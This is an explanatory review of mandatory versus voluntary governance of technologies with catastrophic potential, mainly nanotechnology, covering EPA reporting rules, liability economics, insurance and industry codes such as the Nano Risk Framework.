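# Mandatory and Voluntary Governance of Technologies with Catastrophic Potential, with Nanotechnology as the Main Case

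## What binding rules, voluntary codes and catastrophic risks are

Governments, firms and scientific bodies can limit the harm from a new technology through binding rules and voluntary codes. A binding rule applies to everyone in a defined class and carries a legal penalty for breach. A voluntary code is a set of practices that an organisation chooses to adopt and can abandon without legal penalty. Regulators and industries have used both, often together, for chemical plants, nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre). Choosing between them is hardest when the possible harm is very large and not yet well understood.

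In practice, there is no sharp line between binding rules and voluntary codes. Lawyers use the term soft law for standards, guidelines and codes that set expectations but that a government cannot directly enforce. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) describes a continuum from enforceable law through soft law to no obligation at all. For example, a former American scheme offered fewer inspections and faster permits to firms that adopted an approved environmental management system. It was closer to law than a vague code of conduct is, although firms were free to ignore either. Because the labels "mandatory" and "voluntary" leave out such differences, it is more useful to ask who writes a scheme's rules, whom they cover, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach.

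### Six instruments

The instruments below cover most of what governments and firms have tried. The entries are typical, and individual schemes depart from them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it covers | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | The company | The company | The company, unless it hires an outsider | Bad publicity at most |
| Industry code | A trade association | Its members | Members report on themselves; sometimes outside teams visit | Expulsion at most |
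| Public voluntary programme | A government agency | Firms that sign up | The agency or an auditor, if anyone | Loss of a logo or other benefit |
| Condition on public funding | The funding agency | Organisations that take the money | The organisation's own committee, then the agency | Loss of funding |
| Reporting rule | An agency, under a statute | Every firm in a defined class | The agency | Legal penalty |
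| Pre-market review | A legislature and an agency | Every maker of a new product in a defined class | The agency, before production starts | Legal penalty |

A company's own policy is the simplest of the six. BASF, a German chemical manufacturer, has a code of conduct for its nanotechnology work. A firm with such a code normally judges for itself whether it has complied.

Industry codes vary much more, even under a single name. The best-known is Responsible Care, which the Canadian chemical industry started in 1984, around the time of the disasters at Seveso, Love Canal and Bhopal. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) compares the Canadian version with the French one. From 1993, teams of four assessed the Canadian plants. Two members came from other plants in the industry and two from outside the industry, including one local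 resident. The teams checked whether a plant had put the codes into effect but did not measure its emissions. The Canadian association could expel a company that broke the codes, though by 1998 it had never done so. The French association only recommended its codes, and its members reported on themselves. Most industry codes of the time were weaker than both, with no provision for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

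In a public voluntary programme, a government agency sets the terms and firms are legally free to accept or refuse them. Under the European Union's Eco-Management and Auditing Scheme, for example, a firm that passes an outside review of its environmental management may advertise that it has passed. The programme that matters most for nanotechnology, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, offered no such reward. It ran from January 2008 to December 2009 and invited firms to submit the safety data they already had or, in a more demanding version, to produce new data.

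Conditions on public funding are hard to classify as either binding or voluntary. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, publishes safety guidelines for work with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. An organisation that accepts NIH money for such work must follow the guidelines in all its recombinant DNA projects, including those NIH does not fund. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* also requires each organisation to have a standing biosafety committee that reviews the experiments, and warns that NIH may suspend or end awards after a breach. No law compels a university to take the money, but few research universities could do without it, whereas a company funded by private investment can.

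The United States used the same instrument again in 2026, when the White House issued a policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Institutions and lead scientists must attest that proposed work falls outside the prohibited category, and a new independent board handles federal review, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies. Offenders can lose their federal funding and be banned from new grants for up to five years. The government would need a new act of Congress to extend the policy to privately funded laboratories, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

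A reporting rule legally requires firms to disclose information about their activities but does not restrict those activities. The EPA's 2017 rule for nanoscale substances, published in the eCFR as *Chemical substances manufactured or processed at the nanoscale*, is an example. Manufacturers must report a substance's identity, production volume, manufacturing methods, exposure, environmental releases and any health effects they already know about. For a new form of a substance, the report is normally due 135 days before production. Firms do not need approval or have to run tests, and they may leave out information they gave the EPA under its earlier voluntary programme. Few other technologies allow such a direct comparison of voluntary and mandatory reporting, because here the same agency asked the same industry for overlapping information under both.

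Pre-market review goes further. The Toxic Substances Control Act (*15 USC Ch. 53 Toxic Substances Control*, 2016) forbids anyone to manufacture a new chemical without giving the EPA at least 90 days' notice and waiting for its decision. EPA's *Regulatory Determinations made under Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act* lists five possible findings. The most important for a poorly understood technology is that the available information is insufficient. If the EPA makes this finding, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical, and it may demand tests. A manufacturer that lacks toxicity data can therefore face restrictions under this rule, whereas under the reporting rule it would have little to report about toxicity.

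A scheme's coverage is the share of the relevant firms, products or activities that it reaches. A binding rule does not necessarily have wider coverage than a voluntary code. The American reporting rule exempts any firm whose annual sales, combined with its parent company's, are below $11 million, and pre-market review exempts small research quantities and some chemicals made in low volumes. The signatories of the French Responsible Care charter accounted for 90 per cent of the French industry's turnover, although the charter was weak on checking.

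### Catastrophic potential

A technology has catastrophic potential when it might do very large, irreversible harm and no past accidents of that kind exist to learn from.

There is no agreed threshold for how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Most accounts would include many thousands of deaths, and the extreme scenarios threaten human survival. One practical sign is that the damage would exceed anything the responsible firm could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the firm much less. Whether the harm can be reversed is a separate question from its size. Unlike a faulty car, an organism that has begun to multiply in the wild cannot be recalled.

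Technologies meet these conditions to different degrees. The gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 killed thousands of people, but chemical engineers could study what had gone wrong and change how they built and ran other plants. "Mirror life" meets the conditions more fully. These engineered microbes would be made from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in natural organisms, and in theory they could endanger all life on Earth. Nobody has made one, so there is no accident record to study. The American policy of 2026 bars federal funding for the research, but 虎嗅网 reported that, as of September 2026, no government had banned it by statute and scientists disagreed about whether a ban at this stage was wise.

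The missing record matters because most safety rules come from trial and error. A product goes into use, something goes wrong, investigators trace the cause, and engineers or legislators change the design or the law. This works only if people survive the error, notice it fairly soon and can connect it with its cause. Where a first accident could be catastrophic, society cannot safely wait for it to happen, even though it would provide the most information.

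Years without an accident are also weak evidence of safety. Suppose that a technology has an annual chance of disaster of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and nobody knows which. The probability of twenty years without a disaster is about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰) at the higher risk and about 98 per cent (0.999²⁰) at the lower one. Such a record is only 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk, so it barely helps to distinguish a tolerable risk from one ten times as high. The risk of smaller, more frequent accidents can be estimated much faster. Among a thousand plants, an annual fire risk of 1 in 100 per plant would lead to about ten fires in a single year, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 would lead to about one.

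This causes problems for both binding rules and voluntary codes. Legislators who want a precise rule do not know what to require, and if the technology is changing quickly, the rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect, a difficulty lawyers call the pacing problem. Voluntary codes are also affected, because accidents often prompt an industry to adopt a serious one. Canadian chemical firms faced public anger and the threat of new legislation, while the French charter of 1990 followed no recent disaster and no such threat. Börkey and Lévêque attribute the Canadian code's greater strictness to that pressure. Two countries are weak evidence for a general pattern, but the explanation is plausible.

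Regulators can instead restrict first and relax later. The EPA does this with new nanoscale chemicals because it has limited data on them. Its orders require protective equipment for workers, forbid releases to surface water or directly to the air, and limit each substance to the uses its maker described, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials*. The drawback is that some harmless substances face the same restrictions as dangerous ones. The method also depends on regulators being able to guess how a substance would cause harm, which they usually can for dust and waste water.

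### Two things called nanotechnology

The word "nanotechnology" covers two subjects that have little in common beyond scale.

Nanomaterials have structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A human hair is about 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. At the nanoscale, a familiar substance may be stronger, lighter or more chemically reactive than it is in bulk. The properties that make nanomaterials useful to manufacturers also worry toxicologists. Nanomaterials are used in ordinary commercial goods, including sunscreens, coatings and batteries, and since 2005 the EPA has reviewed almost 300 pre-manufacture notices for new ones.

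The main concern about manufactured nanomaterials is toxicity, especially for workers who breathe them in. *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a survey of national activity by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, describes typical work on the problem. In 2025 Canada published conditions on one type of carbon nanotube, a tiny cylinder of carbon, to reduce a possible inhalation risk. Austrian researchers shredded lithium-ion batteries in a laboratory to find out whether recycling would release nanotubes. The shredding released nanofibres, but workplace concentrations stayed below the recommended American limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre of air. Nobody had yet repeated the measurements in a full-scale recycling plant. Governments have handled similar chemical hazards for decades by measuring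 exposure and setting limits. The harm could be serious, as it was with asbestos, but it would build up with dose and over years, and a manufacturer could stop production.

Regulators have struggled to define even nanomaterials exactly, and the wording of a definition can affect whom a rule covers. The European Commission recommended a definition in 2011 and revised it in 2022, but European laws on different products still use different ones, and the European Parliament rejected an attempt to bring food law into line. The American reporting rule applies only to solids that a firm makes at the nanoscale to obtain new properties.

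Molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable machines, does not exist. People fear that it could lead to new kinds of weapons and to machines that copy themselves beyond anyone's control. If such machines were possible, they would meet all the conditions for catastrophic potential. The Foresight Institute, an American think tank founded in 1986, wrote guidelines to discourage the creation of autonomous self-copying systems. Abbott and colleagues reviewed eleven soft-law schemes for nanotechnology, and only the Foresight guidelines were aimed at the molecular kind. The guidelines had little direct regulatory effect because there was nothing to regulate, but Abbott and colleagues credit them with helping to build an ethical consensus against autonomous self-copying devices.

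Nearly all the evidence about nanotechnology policy therefore concerns nanomaterials, while nearly all the catastrophic scenarios concern molecular nanotechnology. The record on nanomaterials can show whether firms answer when an agency asks for data, how much more they disclose when the law requires it, and how long a rule takes to write. It cannot show that a scheme would stop a reckless or hostile group from building a weapon. If a voluntary programme cannot obtain routine safety data from established manufacturers, there is little reason to expect it to do better where secrecy is worth far more to the participants. A programme that did obtain the data could still fail under those conditions.

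## The case for binding rules

A firm that makes a hazardous product keeps the profit, but much of the harm from an accident may fall on people who have never dealt with the firm. Customers can refuse to buy a product they think is dangerous, but people who live near a chemical plant have no such choice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of accidents and finds that competition partly substitutes for the law when the victims are customers, because a reputation for danger reduces sales. When the victims are strangers, safety depends more on the law. A reactor meltdown or the escape of an engineered microbe would mostly harm strangers, so firms may take the least voluntary care to prevent the worst accidents.

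Firms have other reasons to be careful, and Malloy (2011), in *Nanotechnology Regulation*, accepts that these affect behaviour but argues that they are often not enough. Supporters of self-regulation usually cite three: fear of lawsuits, fear that an accident will discredit the whole technology, and a wish to be a good neighbour. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit, however, has little reason to worry about a disease that will appear in twenty years. A designer who would gladly avoid a dangerous component may not know about the danger, or may lack the authority to change the design.

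The fear of discrediting a technology seems the best foundation for an industry code, since an accident at one firm hurts the others, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania hurt the whole American nuclear industry. But a shared reputation creates free riders, firms that gain from the industry's good name without paying to earn it. Suppose ten firms can each spend $10 million a year on a precaution, and each firm's precaution is worth $3 million a year to every firm in the industry, including itself. If all ten pay, each gains $30 million and comes out $20 million ahead. A firm that drops out pays nothing and still gains $27 million from the other nine, which leaves it $7 million better off than if it had stayed. Every firm faces the same temptation, so the code can collapse although all ten are better off with it. A fine of more than $7 million a year would keep them all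 in, if the regulator reliably imposed it. It would also stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones on price.

Adverse selection is a further problem for public voluntary programmes. A programme that improves its members' reputations but has no entry test or sanctions will tend to attract poor performers, who have the most to gain and need not improve to remain members. As they join, membership does less for a member's reputation, so good performers have less reason to stay. Researchers have tested this prediction on chemical plants.

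The selection runs the other way when a programme asks for safety data and offers no reward, as the EPA's programme for nanomaterials did. Kimbrell writes in *Governance of Nanotechnology and Nanomaterials* that firms with risky products are then the least likely to join, and quotes a consultant's advice to industry in 2009: "Don't test yourself out of a product." American law at the time gave firms another reason to withhold data, because the EPA could restrict a chemical already on the market only by showing that it might present an unreasonable risk, which was difficult without data. An agency that relies on volunteers may therefore receive a sample that makes the products look safer than they are, and have no way to tell by how much.

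### When the firm cannot pay

If victims could always sue and collect, a firm would have to treat their losses as its own, and there would be less need for safety rules. Shavell (1983), an economist at Harvard Law School, argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that lawsuits have the advantage where firms understand a risk better than regulators do, while rules have it where a firm could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. The choice also depends on the cost of running each system. Shavell concludes that governments should directly constrain activities that pose major hazards to health or the environment.

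Inability to pay for harm matters most for catastrophes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since that person can lose only $30,000, the law deters them no more than if the harm were $30,000. A person or firm in this position is called judgment-proof.

A precaution can be worth far more to society than to the firm that would pay for it, because the firm can lose only its assets. Suppose a firm with assets of $1 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $10 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would save society an expected 0.0005 × $100 billion, or $50 million a year, five times its cost. It would save the firm an expected 0.0005 × $1 billion, or $0.5 million a year. A firm that cares only about expected profit would not buy the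 precaution unless its assets exceeded $20 billion.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a stronger incentive, because a careful firm escapes liability. If reasonable care includes the precaution, buying it removes the firm's entire expected loss, and the break-even point falls to $10 billion, which is still ten times what the firm owns.

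The limit on losses also affects whether a firm enters a dangerous business. Without the precaution, the activity imposes an expected $100 million of harm a year, but the firm expects to lose only $1 million, so it would go ahead for a profit of $2 million. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

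Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental liability. The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out a theoretical complication. A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost its safety budget to the victims anyway, so precautions cost it slightly less than they appear to. For rare disasters the discount is trivial, about $5,000 a year in the example.

Even a rich firm may escape paying damages. As Malloy explains, an injured person must prove both that a nanomaterial can cause the disease and that it did so in this case. This is very hard when the disease appears long after exposure and few scientists have studied the material. If victims of the $100 billion accident had only a 1 in 10 chance of winning, the $10 million precaution would save a firm able to pay in full only $5 million in expected damages, so the firm would skip it. The prospect of lawsuits can also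 discourage research into hazards, because the results might help a future plaintiff.

A binding rule avoids the problem of limited assets by punishing the missing precaution instead of the accident. If inspectors always noticed the omission, a fine of about $10 million would be enough, and the firm could afford to pay it. If they noticed one year in four, the fine would have to be about $40 million. The rule therefore depends on inspectors. *EPA and Nanotechnology* (Davies 2007) estimated that the EPA's toxic substances office had the equivalent of at most five or six full-time employees working on nanotechnology.

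### What advocates of nanotechnology rules wanted

The broadest demand for binding rules came from a coalition of environmental, labour and consumer groups. Two American campaign groups, the International Center for Technology Assessment and Friends of the Earth, convened the coalition in January 2007. On 31 July that year it published eight principles, backed by more than 40 organisations and later by more than 70. It wanted governments to treat nanomaterials as new substances and to require an independent review of safety data before a product went on sale. Manufacturers would have to prove that their products were safe, label them, and accept liability for harm. The coalition warned that voluntary initiatives would "only delay or forestall necessary mandatory measures."

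Kimbrell, a lawyer at the International Center for Technology Assessment, supports the warning with the EPA's timetable. The agency began discussing a voluntary programme in 2005, partly because it would be quicker than regulation, but didn't launch it until January 2008. Few firms took part. He also cites American voluntary climate programmes dating from the 1990s, which had failed to reduce emissions. These cases show that voluntary programmes can be slow and weak, but it is harder to show that they delayed a law. The Bush administration maintained that existing laws were adequate for nanotechnology, so there might have been no new ones even without a voluntary programme.

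Davies, who had written the original version of what became the Toxic Substances Control Act, made a more detailed proposal. He called the act extremely deficient for nanotechnology. He asked Congress to remove the obstacles that made it nearly impossible for the EPA to issue rules under the act, and to require manufacturers to produce adequate data. In the meantime, he wanted the EPA to use its existing powers to issue a "significant new use rule" for all nanomaterials, which would require firms to notify the agency before putting a substance to a new use.

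Davies also outlined a compulsory "sustainability plan" for each nanomaterial or product. The manufacturer would analyse its effects from production to disposal, supply data on toxicity and exposure, and explain how it would control the risks. The EPA would not have to approve the plan, but could examine it after a citizen's petition or signs of trouble. Selling a product without a plan would bring strict penalties. Davies still wanted the EPA to launch its voluntary programme and trade associations to write codes. But he doubted that codes could be the main means of controlling risks, because no single trade association represented all the makers of nanomaterials and the large associations had few small members.

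The most telling support for binding rules came from Environmental Defense, an American environmental group that had backed a voluntary EPA programme. It had also been developing safety guidelines for nanomaterials with the chemical company DuPont since 2005, and other campaigners had attacked it for the collaboration. At a public meeting on 2 August 2007, its representative Richard Denison withdrew the group's support for the EPA programme. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, he said that a voluntary programme had made sense as a starting point two years earlier but no longer did. The group now wanted reporting rules for every company that produced, imported or handled engineered nanomaterials. The main chemical and nanotechnology trade associations continued to back the voluntary programme.

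### Insurance as an alternative

Insurance could correct a firm's incentives without a regulator having to write safety rules, because the firm would pay for the risk of a remote disaster every year through its premium. In the example above, an insurer that charged only the expected loss would set the premium for full cover at $100 million a year, falling to $50 million once the firm had adopted the precaution. The firm would then be willing to spend $10 million on the precaution, because its premium would fall by more than that.

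However, the firm would not buy the policy voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only $1 million a year and 99 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that firms in this position may rationally go without insurance. A government would have to make the cover compulsory, and that requirement would be a binding rule.

Compulsory insurance does not always make firms safer either. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that it tends to improve care when insurers can observe what a firm does, and to weaken care when they cannot, because the insurer pays for the accidents. An insurer can easily check that a plant has a safety device, but has more trouble judging how well it trains its operators. The requirement may also drive small firms out of the market when society would be better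 off keeping them.

The insurance market is also too small for the largest harms. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, estimates that a single firm can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, a fifth of the harm in the example. Existing policies almost always exclude nuclear and radiological harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. A firm also cannot insure against liability for its own deliberate attacks.

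Trout also tested whether the leading AI developers could pay a $20 billion bill themselves. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so Trout thought they were extremely unlikely to be judgment-proof. Many start-ups plausibly would be. Anthropic and OpenAI were uncertain cases in 2025, because their ability to pay would have depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

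For an accident of that size, inability to pay is a poor argument for regulating the richest AI developers. The argument would hold for a much larger accident, since $10 trillion of harm would far exceed the combined net assets of the four established companies. Trout earlier treated firms' inability to pay damages as the industry's main problem, but now gives more weight to the race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research that rivals can copy without paying. These pressures affect solvent firms too, and the copying is a form of free riding.

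Trout proposes a law requiring the few most advanced developers to insure against named catastrophic risks, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more. They could not use insurers that they individually owned, but could set up a joint one. Insurers would set many of the detailed safety conditions.

### Rules written in ignorance

Regulators who know little about a technology may target the wrong hazard. Toxicologists normally relate harm to the mass of a substance, but a nanomaterial's toxicity may also depend on its surface area, shape, coating and other properties. Kimbrell lists 16 or more that could be relevant. A limit based on mass could be too strict for a harmless powder and too lenient for a dangerous one.

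Pre-market review of new chemicals was already legally binding in 2005, when the EPA reviewed 15 nanoscale chemicals. It found that only one, a carbon nanotube, had properties that would make it behave differently from the same chemical in a larger form. The EPA decided that the other 14 did not count as "new", so the rules for new chemicals did not apply to them. Davies objected that small particles might enter cells or organs that larger ones could not reach, even if their chemistry was identical.

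Malloy replies that many rules do not need toxicity data. Some American air pollution standards require firms to match the best practice in their industry, without any estimate of the health risk. Other rules make firms disclose what they know, or write and follow a plan for managing hazards. He proposes that regulators start with the best available handling practices and add numerical limits as the science improves. Davies similarly argues that there will always be gaps in knowledge and that oversight helps to fill them.

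This is a good answer for workshop dust, where enclosures and filters can reduce exposure before anyone knows exactly what makes the dust toxic. It is less convincing for a technology whose accidents nobody can yet describe, because there may be no proven practice to require. Planning rules can also prescribe a process without requiring any particular result, a weakness Davies identified in companies' environmental management systems.

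Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, accounts for both the regulator's ignorance and the weaknesses of liability. In the model, neither rules nor lawsuits alone reduce risk by the right amount, and using both is generally best. A rule can set a minimum level of precaution for firms that have little to lose in court, while the threat of a lawsuit gives wealthier firms a reason to act on dangers the regulator has missed.

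## The case for voluntary codes

The main argument for voluntary codes is that they can guide firms years before a rule could. When a technology is new, a legislature does not yet know what to require, but firms already have to decide how their workers should handle it, and few supporters of codes believe that firms left alone will take enough care. Gary Marchant and Kenneth Abbott, law professors at Arizona State University, have made this argument at length for nanotechnology. Abbott and colleagues also expect that law alone will never keep up with such a technology, and that regulators will therefore need codes even after the rules arrive.

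### Law and the pace of change

The pacing problem, in which a technology outruns the law, arises partly from slow procedure. An American agency normally has to collect evidence, propose a rule, answer public comments and perhaps defend the result in court, and the products may have changed before it finishes. Nanotechnology looked like an extreme case. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a Washington research group, kept an inventory of consumer products that used nanomaterials. It listed over 200 products in early 2006 (Breggin and Carothers, *Governing Uncertainty*, 2006) and 803 by August 2008, from 439 companies in 21 countries (Paddock, *An Integrated Approach to Nanotechnology Governance*, 2010). Even Davies, who wanted binding rules, thought officials would always be working with outdated information.

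The inventory probably exaggerates the difficulty. Most of the products were cosmetics, clothing, sports goods and the like, and the same few materials, such as silver, titanium and carbon, kept recurring. An agency that regulates materials could cover many silver-treated products with one decision. Some forecasts were also too bold. Paddock repeated a prediction that molecular systems working much like living ones might appear as early as 2015, but they did not. That failure still gives some support to the case for codes, because a legislature that had believed the forecast would have written a law for products that never came.

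In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can steer it easily because few people depend on it, but nobody knows enough about its effects to choose the right controls. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

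Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution applied the dilemma to nanomaterials in 2008, in a passage Paddock quotes. It did not think a moratorium was enough, and it advised governments to be wary of technologies that would be hard to abandon, to ask how hard any problems would be to fix, and to monitor new materials as they entered products.

The dilemma only partly supports voluntary codes. It is a reason to prefer any measure that is easy to revise, including a law with an expiry date. The argument also depends on having time to undo a harm after discovering it. There might be no such time if an engineered organism spreads after a single accident.

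### Knowledge, revision and borders

Voluntary codes can draw on knowledge that governments lack. A manufacturer knows what it makes, which workers touch it and which steps release dust, and its managers can change those steps without waiting for a rule. The EPA did not have a good list of the firms that handled nanomaterials, as Abbott and colleagues point out. Breggin and Carothers cite a survey that found 1,645 nanotechnology companies in the United States, about half of them small. The materials vary too. *A New Soft Law Approach to Nanotechnology Oversight* (Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott, 2010) cites an estimate of more than 50,000 formulations with different risk profiles. Single-walled carbon nanotubes alone differ widely in size, coating and method of manufacture, and a single rule for nanotubes would treat them all alike.

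However, firms know much less about the hazards. Paddock cites a survey of New England nanotechnology firms in which nearly all, large and small, lacked clear information about the health and environmental risks of nanomaterials. A code can help firms share good handling practices, but not toxicity results that nobody has produced.

An organisation can also revise a code without formal rule-making. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), an American research body with no power to regulate, published a guide to handling nanomaterials at work in 2005 and had updated it by 2009. It also recommended exposure limits for particular materials when no binding limits existed. The Austrian battery researchers used one of these recommended limits.

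But organizations may not use their freedom to revise a code. The European Commission adopted its code for nanotechnology research in February 2008 and intended to update it every two years, but had not revised it four years later.

International bodies rely on voluntary standards partly because few of them have the power to bind private firms. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a nanotechnology committee in 2005, which had published 23 standards by 2012. Bowman (2018) lists 64 nanotechnology standards and 42 under development. Many such standards deal with terminology or measurement, so the totals are weak evidence about safety. But the standards help laboratories in different countries compare their results, and regulators need comparable results before they can write similar rules.

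### The risks of legislating early

A premature law may define its subject badly. Marchant and colleagues argued in 2010 that nanotechnology had no generally accepted definition, and that American agencies could not regulate the whole class without one. Davies himself once said that regulating products by their small size was as rational as regulating everything blue. An agency must also support its factual findings with substantial evidence, or a court may refuse to enforce the rule. Some nanomaterials had harmed laboratory animals and others had seemed inert, so the evidence would not have supported a finding that nanomaterials in general were dangerous.

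A rule based on size would also treat similar risks differently. If every sunscreen with nanoparticles needed a safety test, a conventional sunscreen with an equal or greater risk might not need one. Manufacturers would have a reason to avoid nanomaterials or hide their use. Marchant and colleagues also worried that strict precautions would delay better cancer treatments and cleaner energy, and do more harm than good.

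These objections are strong against a general law on nanotechnology and weaker against a rule for a named material. They barely apply to a reporting rule, which does not require an agency to show that anything is dangerous. Marchant and colleagues acknowledge that a few mandatory reporting requirements already existed, including one in Berkeley, California.

A strict national law may also drive work abroad. Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini (2010), in *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices*, found that China, Japan, South Korea, India and Taiwan were not planning rules specific to nanotechnology, so firms could have moved there to avoid such rules. But these governments were watching European and American rules closely, partly because of the possible effect on trade. If a rule covers everything sold in Europe, a manufacturer cannot escape it by moving the factory.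 The threat of relocation is more serious for laws that restrict research or production.

Supporters of the EPA's voluntary programme, including the main trade associations, wanted to collect data before anyone wrote rules. An agency cannot tell which rule it needs, or whether it needs one, until it knows what firms make and what tests have shown. Firms could volunteer the data they already had, and the agency could then base any rule on evidence. Cooperation might also make firms more open than a legal demand would, but only if they trusted the agency, which was a lot to assume given their reasons to withhold data.

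Voluntary reporting suited some firms better than others. In *Nanotechnology, voluntary oversight, and corporate social performance* (2011), Kuzma and Kuzhabekova found that among firms that joined the EPA programme, older and larger companies, for which nanotechnology was one business among many, tended to submit more of the requested information and claim less of it as confidential.

In March 2010, twelve makers of carbon nanomaterials founded the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon, a more ambitious form of cooperation. The EPA had begun to require a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product. The consortium proposed to test a representative set of materials instead, which would cost its members less and still give the EPA useful data. It promised to publish the results, favourable or not. Abbott and colleagues thought the consortium had strong potential. However, its members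 already faced a legal requirement, so their offer does not show what firms would do without one.

### Three codes for nanotechnology

The Nano Risk Framework was the most practical of the main codes. It came out of the collaboration between Environmental Defense and DuPont, and they published it in June 2007. It asks a company to take six steps:

1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its life cycle, from raw materials to disposal.
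3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Assess the ways of managing them.
5. Decide what to do, document the decision and act on it.
6. Review the decision as new information arrives.

The company has to acknowledge any missing data and explain how it dealt with the gap. DuPont published three worked examples, and the framework includes a model document for sharing the results. But no outsider checks the work, and each company chooses its own target level of safety. Some critics also thought the process was too demanding for small firms.

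People had downloaded the framework more than 3,000 times by July 2008, according to Environmental Defense Fund and DuPont (2008), and about 10,000 times by March 2011. Downloads show only interest, but evidence of use is firmer for a few companies. DuPont made the framework compulsory for all its own nanotechnology work, and Nanostellar, a start-up, announced that it was applying it to its catalysts. General Electric endorsed it. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, encouraged insurers to look for evidence that the projects they covered had followed it, and ISO based a 2011 standard on it. Even so, Abbott and colleagues found little public information about how companies had applied the framework or what difference it had made.

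On 12 April 2007, before the final version appeared, a coalition of 20 groups, including Greenpeace and the United Steelworkers, rejected the draft in *An Open Letter to the International Nanotechnology Community at Large* (2007). In the full text, published by the campaign organisation ETC Group, they said they had refused to take part even as sceptics because their presence would lend the framework legitimacy. They also warned that voluntary schemes delay regulation. The coalition behind the eight principles gave the same warning that July.

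The more workers a code covers, the longer it can delay a rule before the delay cancels its benefit. Suppose that 1,000 workers handle a hazardous material. A code would protect 200 of them at once, and a rule would protect all 1,000 after five years. Using the code until the rule arrives adds 200 × 5, or 1,000, worker-years of protection. But each year that the code delays the rule leaves the other 800 workers unprotected for another year, so the code is worth having only if the delay is less than 15 months. If the code protected 500 workers, the limit would be five years. Because even a short delay makes a code with few adopters harmful on balance, the campaigners' objection is strongest against such codes.

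The Responsible Nano Code had broader backing. Its founders were the fund manager Insight Investment, a nanotechnology trade association, a government-supported business network and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The working group that drafted it included BASF, Unilever and Tesco, as well as academics, a trade union, and consumer and development groups. The code's seven principles covered board responsibility, consultation with outsiders, worker safety, risks to the public and the environment, wider social effects, work with business partners, and openness. A company could comply with a principle or explain why it had not.

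The sponsors planned for an independent body to start comparing companies with the principles in 2009, according to 3BL Media's *Nanotechnology businesses agree ethical guidelines*. This would have been difficult because the code contained no measurable standards of performance. Collinson, Alarcon and colleagues (2010), in *The Responsible NanoCode*, explain that the code's developers did not intend it as an auditable standard.

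Money was the larger obstacle. To avoid conflicts of interest, the project refused contributions from organisations with a commercial interest in nanotechnology. This made the code more credible but ruled out its most obvious source of funds, and other funding shrank in the recession. Cranfield University won the contract to take the code forward but could not fund the work, according to *The Responsible Nano Code (2007)*, an account by SocietyInside, the organisation of Hilary Sutcliffe, who initiated the code. By 2012 Abbott and colleagues judged that the code had languished.

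In its 2008 code for research, the European Commission asked national governments to encourage universities, companies and funding bodies to follow seven principles: meaning, sustainability, precaution, inclusiveness, excellence, innovation and accountability. Under "meaning", research should be understandable to the public and serve the well-being of individuals and society. The Commission also proposed some restrictions on research for ethical and safety reasons, and asked governments to monitor the code's use.

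Mantovani and colleagues surveyed national policies for an EU-funded project on the code and found that countries generally neither adopted nor recommended it. Many had policies with similar aims, but these usually left out the code's restrictions and monitoring. The Netherlands was an exception and planned to make compliance a condition of research funding. The Commission concluded from its own consultations that few people knew about the code and that its general principles were hard to apply. The Commission's main practical response was the CodeMeter, a self-assessment tool for organisations.

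### Codes that nobody checks

If nobody checks compliance, outsiders cannot tell a company that follows a code from one that signs it and does nothing. Customers and insurers therefore cannot reward the careful company for its extra spending. Vague wording makes compliance even harder to judge. The Responsible Nano Code tells companies to "ensure high standards of occupational health and safety", and two firms with very different working conditions could both claim to do this. Abbott and colleagues reviewed eleven schemes and found that none made significant provision for monitoring or offered strong incentives to comply. They expected the schemes to have a modest effect on safety.

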